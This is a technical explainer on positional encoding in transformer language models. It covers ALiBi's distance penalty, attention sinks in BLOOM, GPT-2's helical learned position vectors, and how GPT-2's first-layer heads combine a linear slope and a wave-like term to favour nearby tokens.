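They also trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 461 gigabytes of text. An ALiBi model trained on blocks of 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 8.92 on blocks of 2,048. A model with sine and cosine vectors, trained on blocks of 2,048 for the same amount of time, had a perplexity of 9.01. When trained for the same number of updates instead, the sine and cosine model reached 8.83, so ALiBi's advantage at this size was in training time.

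The perplexity in ALiBi's column could fall even if the model made no use of distant text, because the first tokens of each block have little context and are hard to predict, and longer blocks contain proportionally fewer of them. Press and colleagues checked this by moving the block forward one token at a time, so that each prediction had as much context as the block length allowed. Under this test, longer blocks did little harm to the model trained on 512-token sequences but brought almost no improvement. Its perplexity was 17.98 with blocks of 512 tokens, 17.92 with 1,024 and 18.30 with 3,072.

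Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, found a small loss. They trained 12-layer models on 512 tokens and always scored the same tokens, changing only the amount of text before them. On scientific papers, ALiBi's perplexity rose from 5.57 with 512 tokens to 5.95 with 4,096 and then stayed level. They also trained models in which all heads had the same slope, and models with no penalty but a hard window, beyond which a query could not attend:

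| | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ALiBi slopes | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |
| Slope 1 in all heads | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| Slope 1/64 in all heads | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| Slope 1/256 in all heads | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |
| Window of 100 tokens | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Window of 320 tokens | 6.04 | 178 | 202 |

Steep slopes act like a narrow window. Extra text does no harm because it gets almost no weight, but the model also predicts less well. Chi and colleagues conclude that ALiBi works on long texts largely because it acts as a window. Information can travel further than one window by passing through several layers. But *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* shows that over many layers, the decay also competes with the causal mask's bias toward early tokens.

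A uniform slope of 1/64 was almost as good as the standard mixture at the training length, so perplexity alone gives little reason to vary the slopes, but retrieval tests give a stronger one. Schröder and colleagues trained models of 148 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens and tested whether they could repeat a code hidden in an ordinary document. Over a range of distances within the training length, accuracy (out of 1) was 0.68 with the standard slopes, 0.44 with only steep slopes (about 0.7 to 0.2), and 0.48 with only middling slopes (about 0.04 to 0.02). Models with either restricted set also had higher loss on ordinary text. Schröder and colleagues suggest that the heads with very gentle slopes do most of the retrieval, which fits with these heads needing only a small advantage to attend to distant tokens.

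The model with the standard slopes scored 0.20 on this test beyond the training length. A rotary model scored 0.28 within the training length and 0.00 beyond it, although its loss on ordinary text was slightly lower than ALiBi's.

### What trained heads do with the penalty

The available measurements suggest that training does not cancel much of the penalty, although it could in principle, because content scores in a trained model are not equal. *Wavelet-based Positional Representation for Long Context* (2025) plotted the attention maps of a trained eight-head ALiBi model and found that heads with smaller slopes had wider attention windows.

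Schröder and colleagues found further evidence in the limits of computer arithmetic. In the 16-bit number format common in training, the exponential of anything below about −92 becomes exactly zero. The softmax subtracts the highest score in the row before taking exponentials, so a key whose score is far enough below the highest gets no weight. They calculate distances using a slightly stricter cutoff of about −87, where the format starts to lose precision. With equal content scores, tokens 124 or more places back fall past this cutoff in the head with the steepest penalty of 16, and tokens more than 22,358 places back do so in the head with the gentlest. For a query with 2,048 visible tokens, 36.6 percent of the weights across the 16 heads would be zero.

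They then counted the vanished weights in BLOOM and two other trained ALiBi models, Falcon-RW and MPT. The measured shares closely resembled the calculated curve, which suggests that learned content scores had not changed the windows much. MPT is a weaker test because its code also limits the size of the penalty.

A simpler way to isolate the penalty is to give a model the same word repeatedly. By Yin and colleagues' argument, all the vectors are then identical at every layer, and so are the content scores. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) did this with BLOOM and found nearly even attention that declined with distance, as the formula predicts. The attention sink that BLOOM normally forms on the first token disappeared.

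Sinks are common in BLOOM on ordinary text. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) measured the average weight that each head gave the first token in four BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Between 31 and 44 percent of the heads were abnormal by his criteria, nearly all because they gave the first token more than half of their attention. In the models with 16 heads per layer, the abnormal heads were concentrated among the last seven in each layer.

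Schallon is wrong to blame the collapse on steep penalties, because his own list of slopes shows that the last heads have the gentlest ones, from 1/32 to 1/256. He is also wrong that the first token has a penalty of zero. It is always the farthest token from the query, so it has the largest penalty. For a query at position 200, that penalty is 141 in the steepest head and 0.8 in the gentlest. The steepest heads therefore cannot form a sink on the first token except near the start of a text, while the gentlest can do so with only a small penalty.

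A head with a gentle slope can form a sink, but the slope does not make this inevitable. Schallon randomly reinitialized the query, key and value matrices of the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and retrained those heads with the same slopes. The number of heads he classed as healthy rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. Perplexity on 12 unrelated prompts also rose, from 21.45 to 28.76, so it is less clear that the model improved. Sinks also form without any penalty. In small models trained for *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), a measure of how often heads attend strongly to the first token was 20.78 percent with ALiBi and 20.35 percent with no positional encoding.

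### Changing the shape of the decay

Press and colleagues first tried letting the model learn its slopes, but those models did not handle longer texts well. Later designs have changed how the penalty grows. Schröder and colleagues replaced the distance Δ with ln(Δ + 1). With equal content scores, the weights are then proportional to (Δ + 1)^(−m) instead of e^(−mΔ). For slopes below 1, their sum grows without limit as the text lengthens. The head therefore no longer has a fixed window, and the previous token's weight again shrinks in long texts.

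In retrieval tests beyond the training length, this change raised the score from 0.08 to 0.77 when the code stood at the start of the prompt, followed by repetitive filler, but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.03 when the code was hidden inside an ordinary document. *Robust Filter Attention* (2025) derives a bias between these two forms. This bias is nearly linear at short distances and then either grows logarithmically or levels off.

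*Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times* (2024) used language models to estimate how long people take to read each word. Models with a slope of 1 or 1/4 in every head did better than a model with no penalty, but a mixture of slopes did best. *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), also a study of human reading, tests models in which all the slopes shrink or grow together during training.

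The decay can also depend on the text. The *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) computes a number between 0 and 1, called a forget gate, from the vector at each position. Each head has its own gates, with learned parameters. If f_k is the gate at position k, the head adds this bias to the score:

log f_(j+1) + log f_(j+2) + … + log f_i

If every gate equals e^(−m), the logarithms sum to −m(i − j), which is the ALiBi penalty with slope m. A slope of 1/2 corresponds to a constant gate of 0.61, and a slope of 1/256 corresponds to a gate of 0.996. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) proves the same equivalence, and *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) treats both designs as forms of exponential decay.

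When gates vary, distance in tokens no longer determines the penalty. Suppose a head's gate is 0.99 at ordinary tokens and 0.1 at the start of a new paragraph. Each ordinary token then adds 0.01 to the penalty, and the start of a new paragraph adds 2.3, as much as about 229 ordinary tokens. The head could therefore favour the current paragraph whatever its length. The *Forgetting Transformer* reports better results with such gates than with ALiBi's fixed penalty.

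This bias, too, is equivalent to a bonus on the keys. If F_i is the sum of the log gates from the start of the text to position i, the bias is F_i − F_j, and F_i cancels just as mi does in ALiBi. This leaves −F_j, which rises with the key's position in steps that depend on the text. A low gate therefore penalizes all earlier tokens equally for every later query, even if one of them is highly relevant to that query. Only a large enough content score can offset this penalty.

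## GPT-2's learned position vectors and their helix

ALiBi adds a bias toward nearby tokens directly to the attention scores. In a model with position vectors, each head has to compute any such bias from the vectors, using its own query and key matrices. The biases a head can compute depend on how the vectors are arranged relative to one another.

### Rotating fixed sine and cosine vectors

The original transformer of 2017 used fixed vectors, which are the easiest to analyse. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, give the formula. It fills each vector two coordinates at a time, and for position i the k-th pair is

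(sin ωₖi, cos ωₖi), with ωₖ = 10000^(−2k/D)

D is the number of entries in the vector, 512 in the original model. The frequency ωₖ is the angle in radians that the pair turns from one token to the next. It falls from 1 in the first pair to about 0.0001 in the last.

Since sin a sin b + cos a cos b = cos(a − b), each pair adds one cosine to the dot product of two position vectors:

pᵢ · pⱼ = cos ω₀(i − j) + cos ω₁(i − j) + …

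The dot product therefore depends only on the offset, as *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes. It is highest at offset 0, where every cosine is 1. With 512 coordinates, it falls to 97 percent of that maximum at offset 1, 68 percent at offset 10 and somewhat under half at offset 100. A head that used these vectors unchanged as queries and keys would tend to score nearby tokens higher than distant ones, but would give its highest score to the query's own token.

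To look back n tokens, the head can rotate each pair in the query back by the angle ωₖn. This gives (sin ωₖ(i − n), cos ωₖ(i − n)), the pair for the position n places earlier. The cosines in the dot product become cos ωₖ(i − j − n), and their sum is highest when j = i − n. The angles do not depend on i, so one fixed matrix works for every query. According to *Improve Transformer Models with Better Relative Position Embeddings* (2020), the designers of the 2017 model chose these waves because they expected a model to learn such a step easily. RoPE later built a similar rotation into every head.

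The sharpness of the peak depends on the frequency. The table gives the value of a single cosine, which is 1 at its peak. The last column gives the factor by which a head would have to multiply the cosine for the token at the peak to score 1 higher than the token beside it. That difference would give the token at the peak 2.72 times the attention weight of its neighbor.

| Frequency | One token from the peak | Ten tokens from the peak | Tokens to the next peak | Factor needed |
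|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.54 | 63 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 628 | 20,000 |

A fast pair separates neighbouring tokens well but soon repeats. If it peaks at offset 1, it is back at 0.96 at offset 7. A slow pair has only one peak within several hundred tokens, but it is so broad that the previous token scores almost the same as the fifty tokens around it. A head that singles out the previous token in a long text needs both fast and slow pairs.

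### The shape that training found

GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, has a table of 1,024 position vectors with 768 numbers each. Training arranged these vectors in a curve, though no rule ties the vector for position 500 to the one for position 501. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted them using principal component analysis, a method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions account for about 90 percent of the variance, and when the vectors are plotted along them, successive positions follow a helix.

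Each coordinate of a helix either follows a wave or rises steadily, which explains two earlier observations that Yedidia mentions. Many coordinates of GPT-2's position vectors look like sine waves when plotted against position, and the cosine similarity between pairs of vectors rises and falls periodically.

Yedidia repeated the plot for nine GPT-2 models, four from OpenAI and five that Stanford researchers trained on a different collection of text. Eight had a clear helix, but the curve for OpenAI's largest model, GPT-2 XL, only loosely resembled one. The Stanford helices were less regular and had more loops. In the OpenAI models, the first hundred or so positions strayed from the curve and lay farther apart than later ones. Leaving them out considerably increased the share of variance that three directions explained.

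The positions at the two ends, 0 and 1,023, are outliers, and position 0 also has a special role in attention. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) compared the keys that come from each position's signal with the constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query. It found that in layers 4 to 11, the key from position 0 points in nearly the same direction as the constant vector, while the keys from other positions point away from it. This raises the first token's attention score for every query.

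*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* reports that position vectors also form a helix in a much simpler transformer, which has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The dot product between two of these vectors first falls with distance and then oscillates. The vector for position 0 has a negative dot product with its neighbours, and the vector for position 1,023 sits near the centre of the plot. A reader of Yedidia's post had suggested that the helix might come from GELU, the function GPT-2 applies inside its feed-forward layers. The small model has no such layers, so GELU cannot be necessary for the helix.

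### Why a straight line would not do

Yedidia could not explain why training produced a helix rather than a straight line, which a human designer might have chosen, with one coordinate counting from 0 to 1,023. Commenters on his post suggested that with a helix, a head could look back a fixed number of tokens by applying the same rotation at every position. One replied that a line should work just as well, because moving n places along a line is also the same step at every position.

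The algebra of the dot product favours the helix. On a line, pᵢ = a + iu for two fixed vectors a and u. With M again standing for the product of the query and key matrices, the position-to-position term is

pᵢMpⱼᵀ = aMaᵀ + i · uMaᵀ + j · (aMuᵀ + i · uMuᵀ)

For a given query, only j varies, so the term rises or falls steadily along the text. The highest score therefore goes to either the first token or the query's own token. Such a head can imitate ALiBi, but it cannot score the previous token above both of its neighbors.

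On a helix, the coordinates are sin ωi, cos ωi and a multiple of i, and a head can produce the term

A cos ω(i − j − n) + Bj

The cosine peaks at offset n and again at every full turn beyond it. The second part adds a small bonus for later keys, which makes the nearest of these peaks the highest. If B is too large, the bonus also shifts the peak toward the query.

Another argument for the helix concerns the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before attention, which divides the sum of the token embedding e and the position vector p by its length. *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere* (Gibson, 2025) shows that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions. Token embeddings are almost at right angles to the position vectors, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.15, so the length of the sum is close to √(|e|² + |p|²).

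Suppose a word's embedding has length 3 and is perpendicular to the position vector added to it. If the position vector also has length 3, the embedding is 71 percent as long as their sum (3 divided by 4.24), but if the position vector has length 6, the figure falls to 45 percent. After the rescaling, the same word would therefore reach the first layer with a different strength depending on its position. Position vectors of equal length avoid this. They can lie on a circle but not along a long line, and a helix that climbs slowly comes close to keeping them equal. Gibson gives a reason why equal lengths would be useful, but neither he nor the commenters trained a model without the rescaling to see whether the helix disappeared.

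### Learned waves in other models

Kamoda and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yamamoto and Matsuzaki, who found that the position vectors of RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, also become sinusoid-like in training and that these waves help the model attend strongly to nearby tokens. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so a bonus for later keys would draw its attention to the end of the text. To favour neighbours on both sides, it needs a pattern that peaks near the query, such as a wave. In a causal model, either a wave or a bonus for later keys can favour nearby tokens. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki saw different trends in causal models and left them to later work. Kamoda and colleagues found that GPT-2's first layer combines a wave with a linear bonus.

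Periodic vectors are common in causal models, but some do without them. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared the cosine similarity of position vectors in several families:

| Models | Training text | How similarity changes with distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all sizes | Web pages | Strong oscillation |
| OPT, 350 million parameters | General text | Oscillation like GPT-2's |
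| OPT, 125 million and 1.3 billion or more | General text | No regular oscillation |
| Galactica, smaller sizes | Academic papers | Oscillation |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | Academic papers | Mostly a plain decline |

CodeParrot, which has GPT-2's architecture but was trained on Python code, also had a periodic pattern. The peaks did not line up across models, so Luo and Love doubt that they reflect units of text such as sentences or paragraphs. They leave open whether the oscillations help the model or are a by-product of training. The models share a decline in similarity over short distances, which a head needs in order to prefer nearby tokens. Models without the oscillation presumably rely on that decline alone.

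### Separating position from context in later layers

Beyond the first layer, the residual stream mixes the position vectors with the outputs of other layers, so there is no separate position vector to plot. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, recover one by averaging. They run a model on many texts of equal length and split the vector for text c at position t into four parts:

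h(c, t) = mean + position(t) + context(c) + remainder(c, t)

The mean is the average over all texts and positions. The position part is the average over all texts at position t, minus the mean. The context part is the average over all positions in text c, minus the mean. Whatever is left is the remainder. Here is the calculation for a single coordinate, with two texts of two tokens and invented values:

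| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Text B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The mean is 4. The position parts are −1 and 1, and the context parts are 2 for text A and −2 for text B. The value 8 is the sum of the mean (4), a position part (1), a context part (2) and a remainder (1). With thousands of texts, the effects of the words at any given position largely average out, and the effect of position remains.

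Song and Zhong applied the split to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, usually with 6,400 texts. They left out the first token because it receives a large share of attention, which distorts the plots. The table gives averages across layers for web text. "Dimensions" is a statistical estimate of how many directions the position part occupies. "Relative size" compares the strongest direction of the position part with the strongest direction of the whole, after subtracting the mean. The last column is the cosine similarity between position parts and context parts.

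| Model | Encoding | Dimensions | Relative size | Similarity to context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | Learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2, the position part occupies around ten directions out of at least 768. Song and Zhong also describe it as nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to context, so that a head can read one without affecting the other. The measured similarity between position and context supports this for GPT-2 and BERT, but in BLOOM and Llama 2 it is higher than the value of about 0.1 that Song and Zhong give for random vectors.

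The shape also differs more between models than the dimension estimates suggest. The paper also measures stable rank, which is the total squared size of the position part divided by the squared size along its strongest direction. A circle has a stable rank of 2 and a straight line has 1. The stable rank stays near 1.9 through most layers of GPT-2, but it is around 1.3 in most layers of BLOOM and almost exactly 1 in Llama 2 beyond the input, so position lies mostly along a single direction in BLOOM and Llama 2.

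BLOOM and Llama 2 have no position vectors, and their position parts are tiny before the first layer. In BLOOM, the position part's relative size rises from 0.012 to 0.138 in the first layer alone. The layers must have added this information. In GPT-2, the relative size stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then drops to 0.08 at the output, where a token's position is no longer necessary.

Some of the helix in GPT-2's later layers could be a copy of the original position vectors, carried upward by the residual stream. Song and Zhong reject copying as the reason the position part keeps its shape, because they found that the average vector grows about elevenfold in the first layer and ends up almost at right angles to what it was before. But they compared whole vectors, including the mean, and adding a large constant to every vector would produce both results without changing the position part. GPT-2's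 early heads also write position information of their own.

Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, plotted the curve in GPT-2's middle layers. They call the model GPT-2 Large but number its layers from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 small. They averaged the residual stream over 128 book excerpts and over layers 2 to 8, then plotted every pair of six principal components. All 15 plots showed a clear pattern. In LLaMa-7B, a rotary model, the early positions formed a long tail that led into a dense cloud, and the pattern vanished in the later components. Ning and colleagues could not tell whether this came from RoPE or from averaging over more and more earlier tokens, an effect the causal mask produces on its own. Averaging the residual stream also removes most of the variation due to content, so the plots show the shape of the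 position signal but not its strength.

### Smoothness and its limits

Song and Zhong attribute both the low dimension and the spiral to smoothness. If the dot products between position parts change gradually from each position to the next, a few slow waves are enough to approximate them, and Song and Zhong prove a bound on the error. This makes the helix less surprising, because a smooth enough sequence of vectors will tend to show waves in its principal components.

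To measure smoothness, they broke the matrix of dot products into waves of increasing frequency. In GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies accounted for 95 percent of the sum of squares, and the ten lowest for more than 99 percent. They found that the matrix for the original 2017 transformer's fixed position vectors was less smooth, with sharp spikes on the diagonal and more of its content at high frequencies.

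The structure does not depend on the meaning of the input, since the ten lowest frequencies still accounted for 96 percent when BLOOM was given random tokens. The share was around 50 percent in a small transformer trained only to add numbers, so the training data does affect it. The structure also depends on the architecture. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained a BERT-style model that keeps position in a separate channel of 48 numbers. Two principal components held 94.1 percent of the variance in its learned position vectors, and both were slow waves. In a comparison model that added position vectors to the embeddings in the usual way, two components held only 23.4 percent and fast waves dominated.

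Because the position vectors vary smoothly, a head can easily favour the general neighbourhood of a token but has difficulty picking out one neighbour. Song and Zhong used texts of 512 tokens, so the three lowest frequencies are a constant and waves at least 512 tokens long. A head using only a 512-token wave would have to multiply it by about 13,000 for the previous token to score 1 higher than the query's own token. A sharp previous-token head in GPT-2 probably relies on the weaker, higher-frequency components outside the main helix. The estimated dimension at GPT-2's input is about 15, well above the three in Yedidia's plot, which leaves some room for these components.

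### From the shape to the heads that use it

All 12 heads in GPT-2's first layer receive the same position vectors, but each head multiplies them by its own matrices. These matrices can rotate the vectors so that the head attends a fixed number of tokens back, such as one or five. They can also reduce the vectors to a linear slope over position, or discard them. The helix makes attention at a fixed distance possible, but its presence doesn't show that any head uses it.

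Song and Zhong argue that attention to nearby tokens follows from smoothness. If a head's position-to-position scores are smooth and highest at the query's own position, the neighbouring positions must also score highly. The position vectors can make the scores smooth, but where they peak depends on the head. Song and Zhong found that in over 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, scores computed from the position parts plus the mean peaked at the query's own position for more than 80 percent of positions. The other heads fell below that threshold, although their position vectors were equally smooth. A head that peaks at the query's own position also differs from a previous-token head, which attends most to the position just before it.

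The same vectors may also serve other purposes. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* describes a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure how far apart two copies of the same token are. The mechanism requires positions to lie on a smooth curve, but it doesn't involve looking back a fixed number of tokens.

Results for other helices in language models show why intervention is needed. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, and their causal tests gave strong evidence that the models use it for addition and subtraction. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reported a different result for a helix that tracks the number of characters in a line of text. Fine-tuning made this helix more regular and the model better at placing line breaks, but copying only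 the improved helix into the original model reduced its error only from 13.5 to 12.9. Copying a different low-dimensional part of the vectors, or vectors from later layers, recovered much more of the improvement.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that a probe can easily read position from a component even when that component contributes little to the variance of a head's output.

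## GPT-2's first layer: a linear and a wave-like preference for near tokens

Kamoda and colleagues used the parameters of GPT-2 small to calculate what each of its 12 first-layer heads, numbered 0 to 11, does with the helix. They wanted to explain how a model puts split words back together. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". Many researchers think a model's early layers combine such pieces into a representation of the whole word, a process they call detokenization.

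A head that helps with this has to attend from "tarian" to a nearby token that could plausibly begin the word. Earlier studies of detokenization measured attention within words and phrases without separating the preference for nearby tokens from the preference for plausible ones. Kamoda and colleagues looked for the preference for nearby tokens in the position vectors and the preference for plausible ones in the token embeddings.

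### From LayerNorm to six terms

The main obstacle is LayerNorm, the rescaling that GPT-2 applies before attention. For a vector of 768 numbers, it has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of the 768 numbers from each of them.
2. Divide by their standard deviation, σ.
3. Multiply each number by a learned constant.
4. Add another learned constant to each number.

Steps 1 and 3 together multiply the vector by a fixed matrix. The head then multiplies by Q and K, so Kamoda and colleagues fold the fixed matrix into Q and K. Step 4 adds the same vector at every position, which becomes part of the constants that GPT-2 already adds to its queries and keys. The folding doesn't change the model's outputs, and it leaves only the division by σ, which differs from token to token.

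With the folded matrices, the query at position i is xᵢQ/σᵢ + c and the key at position j is xⱼK/σⱼ + b, where c and b are constant vectors. The softmax ignores b, but it does not ignore c, because the dot product of c with a key differs between keys. Let M again stand for the product of Q and the transpose of K, divided by √d, and let u be c times the transpose of K, also divided by √d. The part of the score that affects attention is

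sᵢⱼ = xᵢMxⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) + uxⱼᵀ / σⱼ

Replacing each x with e + p, the token embedding plus the position vector, gives four terms from the first part and two from the second. The table's last column gives an invented example of a preference each term could produce.

| Term | Formula | Possible preference |
|---|---|---|
| Token-to-token | eᵢMeⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | "tarian" favours "Liber" |
| Position-to-position | pᵢMpⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | Position 500 favours position 499 |
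| Token-to-position | eᵢMpⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | "tarian" favours position 499 |
| Position-to-token | pᵢMeⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ) | Position 500 favours "Liber" |
| Key-only token | ueⱼᵀ / σⱼ | Every query favours rare words |
| Key-only position | upⱼᵀ / σⱼ | Every query favours later positions |

### A slope and a wave

Either the key-only position term or the position-to-position term can make a head prefer near tokens regardless of the text. Kamoda and colleagues calculated both terms for every head and describe heads 1 and 7 in detail.

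In these two heads, the key-only position term rises almost linearly across the context, apart from the first and last few positions. With the causal mask, a linear rise favours near tokens and gives the same attention weights as ALiBi's distance penalty, although GPT-2 has no such penalty built in. The slope does not depend on LayerNorm's division by σ. Kamoda's web page *Attention Bias and Positional Encoding (GPT2)* plots the product of the query constant, the key matrix and the position vectors without that division, and nearby keys still have the advantage.

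The position-to-position term depends on the query's position, so each query position has its own curve. For a query at position 500, the curve rises and falls in waves along the text and is high near the query. A helix makes this combination of a slope and a wave possible.

### Two heads at position 500

For a query at position 500, Kamoda and colleagues added the two positional terms and applied the softmax to the sum. Almost all the attention fell on the last few tokens, and the waves nearly disappeared from the weights. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, a token on an earlier crest that scores 5 below the nearest keys gets less than a hundredth of the weight of a nearby token, even though the crest is easy to see in a plot of the scores.

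This prediction comes from the model's parameters and assumes that the tokens themselves don't affect attention. To test it, Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages built to resemble GPT-2's training data, and recorded the attention weights from position 500. In head 7, the measured weights resembled the predicted curve, with most attention on the nearest tokens. Head 1 instead attended mostly to the query's own token.

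The token-to-token term explains the difference. In head 1, this term is highest when the query and key are the same token, which is always the case at the query's own position. Kamoda and colleagues give its range as −47 to 127, or about −6 to 16 after division by √d, which is 8 in GPT-2 small. The position-to-position term in the same head varies by only about 40 over most positions, or 5 after the division. A difference of 5 can multiply a key's weight by about 150, and a difference of 16 by nearly 9 million.

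Position still affects head 1's attention when a token occurs more than once. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, an earlier post by Gibson, classes heads 1 and 5 as duplicate-token heads, which attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Head 5 attends about equally to copies throughout the text, while head 1 attends only to nearby ones. All copies have the same token embedding, so head 1's preference for nearby copies comes from the positional terms.

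### Which terms matter

To check that they had not overlooked an important term, Kamoda and colleagues removed each of the six terms in turn and recalculated the attention weights. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they become more different. They needed actual text for this step because the real weights depend on the tokens.

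The token-to-token term, the key-only token term, and the two purely positional terms had relatively large effects. The two mixed terms, token-to-position and position-to-token, had smaller effects. Ke and colleagues had found that the mixed terms were nearly uniform in BERT, so the results are consistent across the two models even though BERT has no causal mask.

Removing one term at a time can make some terms look less important than they are. The slope and the wave both favour near tokens, so when one is removed, the other still supplies part of the preference. The comparison shows that each contributes something the other terms do not fully replace, but it does not show how much of the preference comes from each.

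The key-only token term gives some tokens a higher score for every query. Rare tokens tend to get the higher scores. The rank correlation between a token's score and how often it occurs in OpenWebText is −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. Rare tokens also have embeddings with a larger variance, but LayerNorm removes nearly all the differences in length between token embeddings. The relationship with frequency remains after LayerNorm, so the scores must depend on the direction of the embeddings.

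### Joining the pieces of a word

The token-to-token term can show which pairs of tokens a head would connect if position played no part. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the second token of a pair and calculated the term with each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary as the first. In head 7, the two highest-scoring first tokens for "iens" were "sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head connected "Korea" with "North" and "South", "chloride" with "aluminum", "copper" and "sodium", and "Jackson" with "Michael", "Peter", "Jesse" and "Janet". In head 4, "Liber" scored highest for "tarian".

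Examples like these are easy to pick out from a large vocabulary, so they also compared the full rankings with counts of adjacent token pairs in OpenWebText. Their measure, AUROC, is 1 if tokens that precede the given token in the text always outscore tokens that don't, and 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance. They averaged it over all second tokens. The table shows their results alongside the earlier post's classification, which is based partly on how far back each head's positional preference reaches.

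| Head | AUROC | Where the head mostly attends |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 | The previous 5 tokens |
| 11 | 0.81 | Uncertain |
| 6 | 0.79 | The previous 50 tokens or so |
| 0 | 0.73 | The previous 50 tokens or so |
| 4 | 0.69 | The previous 5 tokens |
| 3 | 0.63 | The previous 5 tokens |
| 10 | 0.62 | The previous 50 tokens or so, especially copies |
| 2 | 0.55 | The previous 50 tokens or so |
| 8 | 0.44 | The previous 50 tokens or so |
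| 1 | 0.40 | Nearby copies of the current token |
| 9 | 0.40 | The previous 50 tokens or so |
| 5 | 0.29 | Copies of the current token anywhere |

Only head 7 combines a very high AUROC with a short reach. Heads 11, 6 and 0 rank likely word pairs better than heads 3 and 4, but their longer reach makes them less suited to joining tokens into words, because a matching token 30 places back is rarely part of the current word. The post therefore names heads 3, 4 and 7 as the detokenization heads. The duplicate-token heads, 1 and 5, score below chance because a token rarely comes directly after a copy of itself.

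The softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of exponentials, so the effects of the two preferences multiply. In an example with invented scores, the text is "Peter told Michael Jackson" and the query is at "Jackson". Both first names match "Jackson" well, and each step back lowers a token's score by 1.

| | Peter | told | Michael | Jackson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
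| Score from the tokens | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight from position alone | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Weight from the tokens alone | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Weight from both | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

Position alone puts most of the attention on the query's own token, and token content alone cannot distinguish the two names. Together they give "Michael" more than three quarters of the weight. A gentle preference for near tokens is therefore enough for the head to join words, even without positional scores that single out the previous token.

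Most common words are a single token, which leaves such a head nothing to join. Kamoda and colleagues point out that attention to the preceding tokens should then switch off, but they leave the search for such a switch to later work. They also examined only the attention scores, not the value vectors, so they have not shown that head 7 passes on the information later layers would need to represent the whole word.

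### The first and last position vectors

The outlying position vectors at the two ends of GPT-2's context also have unusual variances. The variance of a vector's 768 entries is about the same for most positions, but it is exceptionally large at position 0 and very small at position 1,023.

LayerNorm divides by σ, which is larger at position 0 because the variance there is large, so every term in the first key's score shrinks toward zero. In the heads that Kamoda and colleagues discuss, the score of position 0 is negative before this division, so shrinking it raises it. Suppose the key-only position term is −4 before the division at both positions 0 and 1, and σ is 0.32 at position 0 and 0.16 at position 1. The term becomes −12.5 at position 0 and −25 at position 1. After the further division by 8, the first token scores about 1.6 higher than the second, which gives it nearly five times the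 weight.

Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule that raises a key's score if the key is at position 0. The rule can apply in every head and for every query, because σⱼ depends only on the vector at the key. But dividing by σⱼ raises the score only in heads where the value before the division is negative, and would lower it where that value is positive.

They suggest that the model uses the rule to make the first token an attention sink. They cite a 2024 study of GPT-2 medium by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that the value vector of the marker that opens a text was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. Attention to that marker would therefore add very little to the residual stream.

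In the first layer, the sink matters most in short contexts. The key-only position term in heads 1 and 7 is high at position 0, but for a query at position 500, the softmax of the combined positional terms gives position 0 very little weight because the slope has raised the scores of the nearest tokens well above the first token's. The model's other parameters can also draw attention to the start. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* finds that the marker token has a large content score in several heads, which reduces their attention to ordinary words over roughly the first 50 positions.

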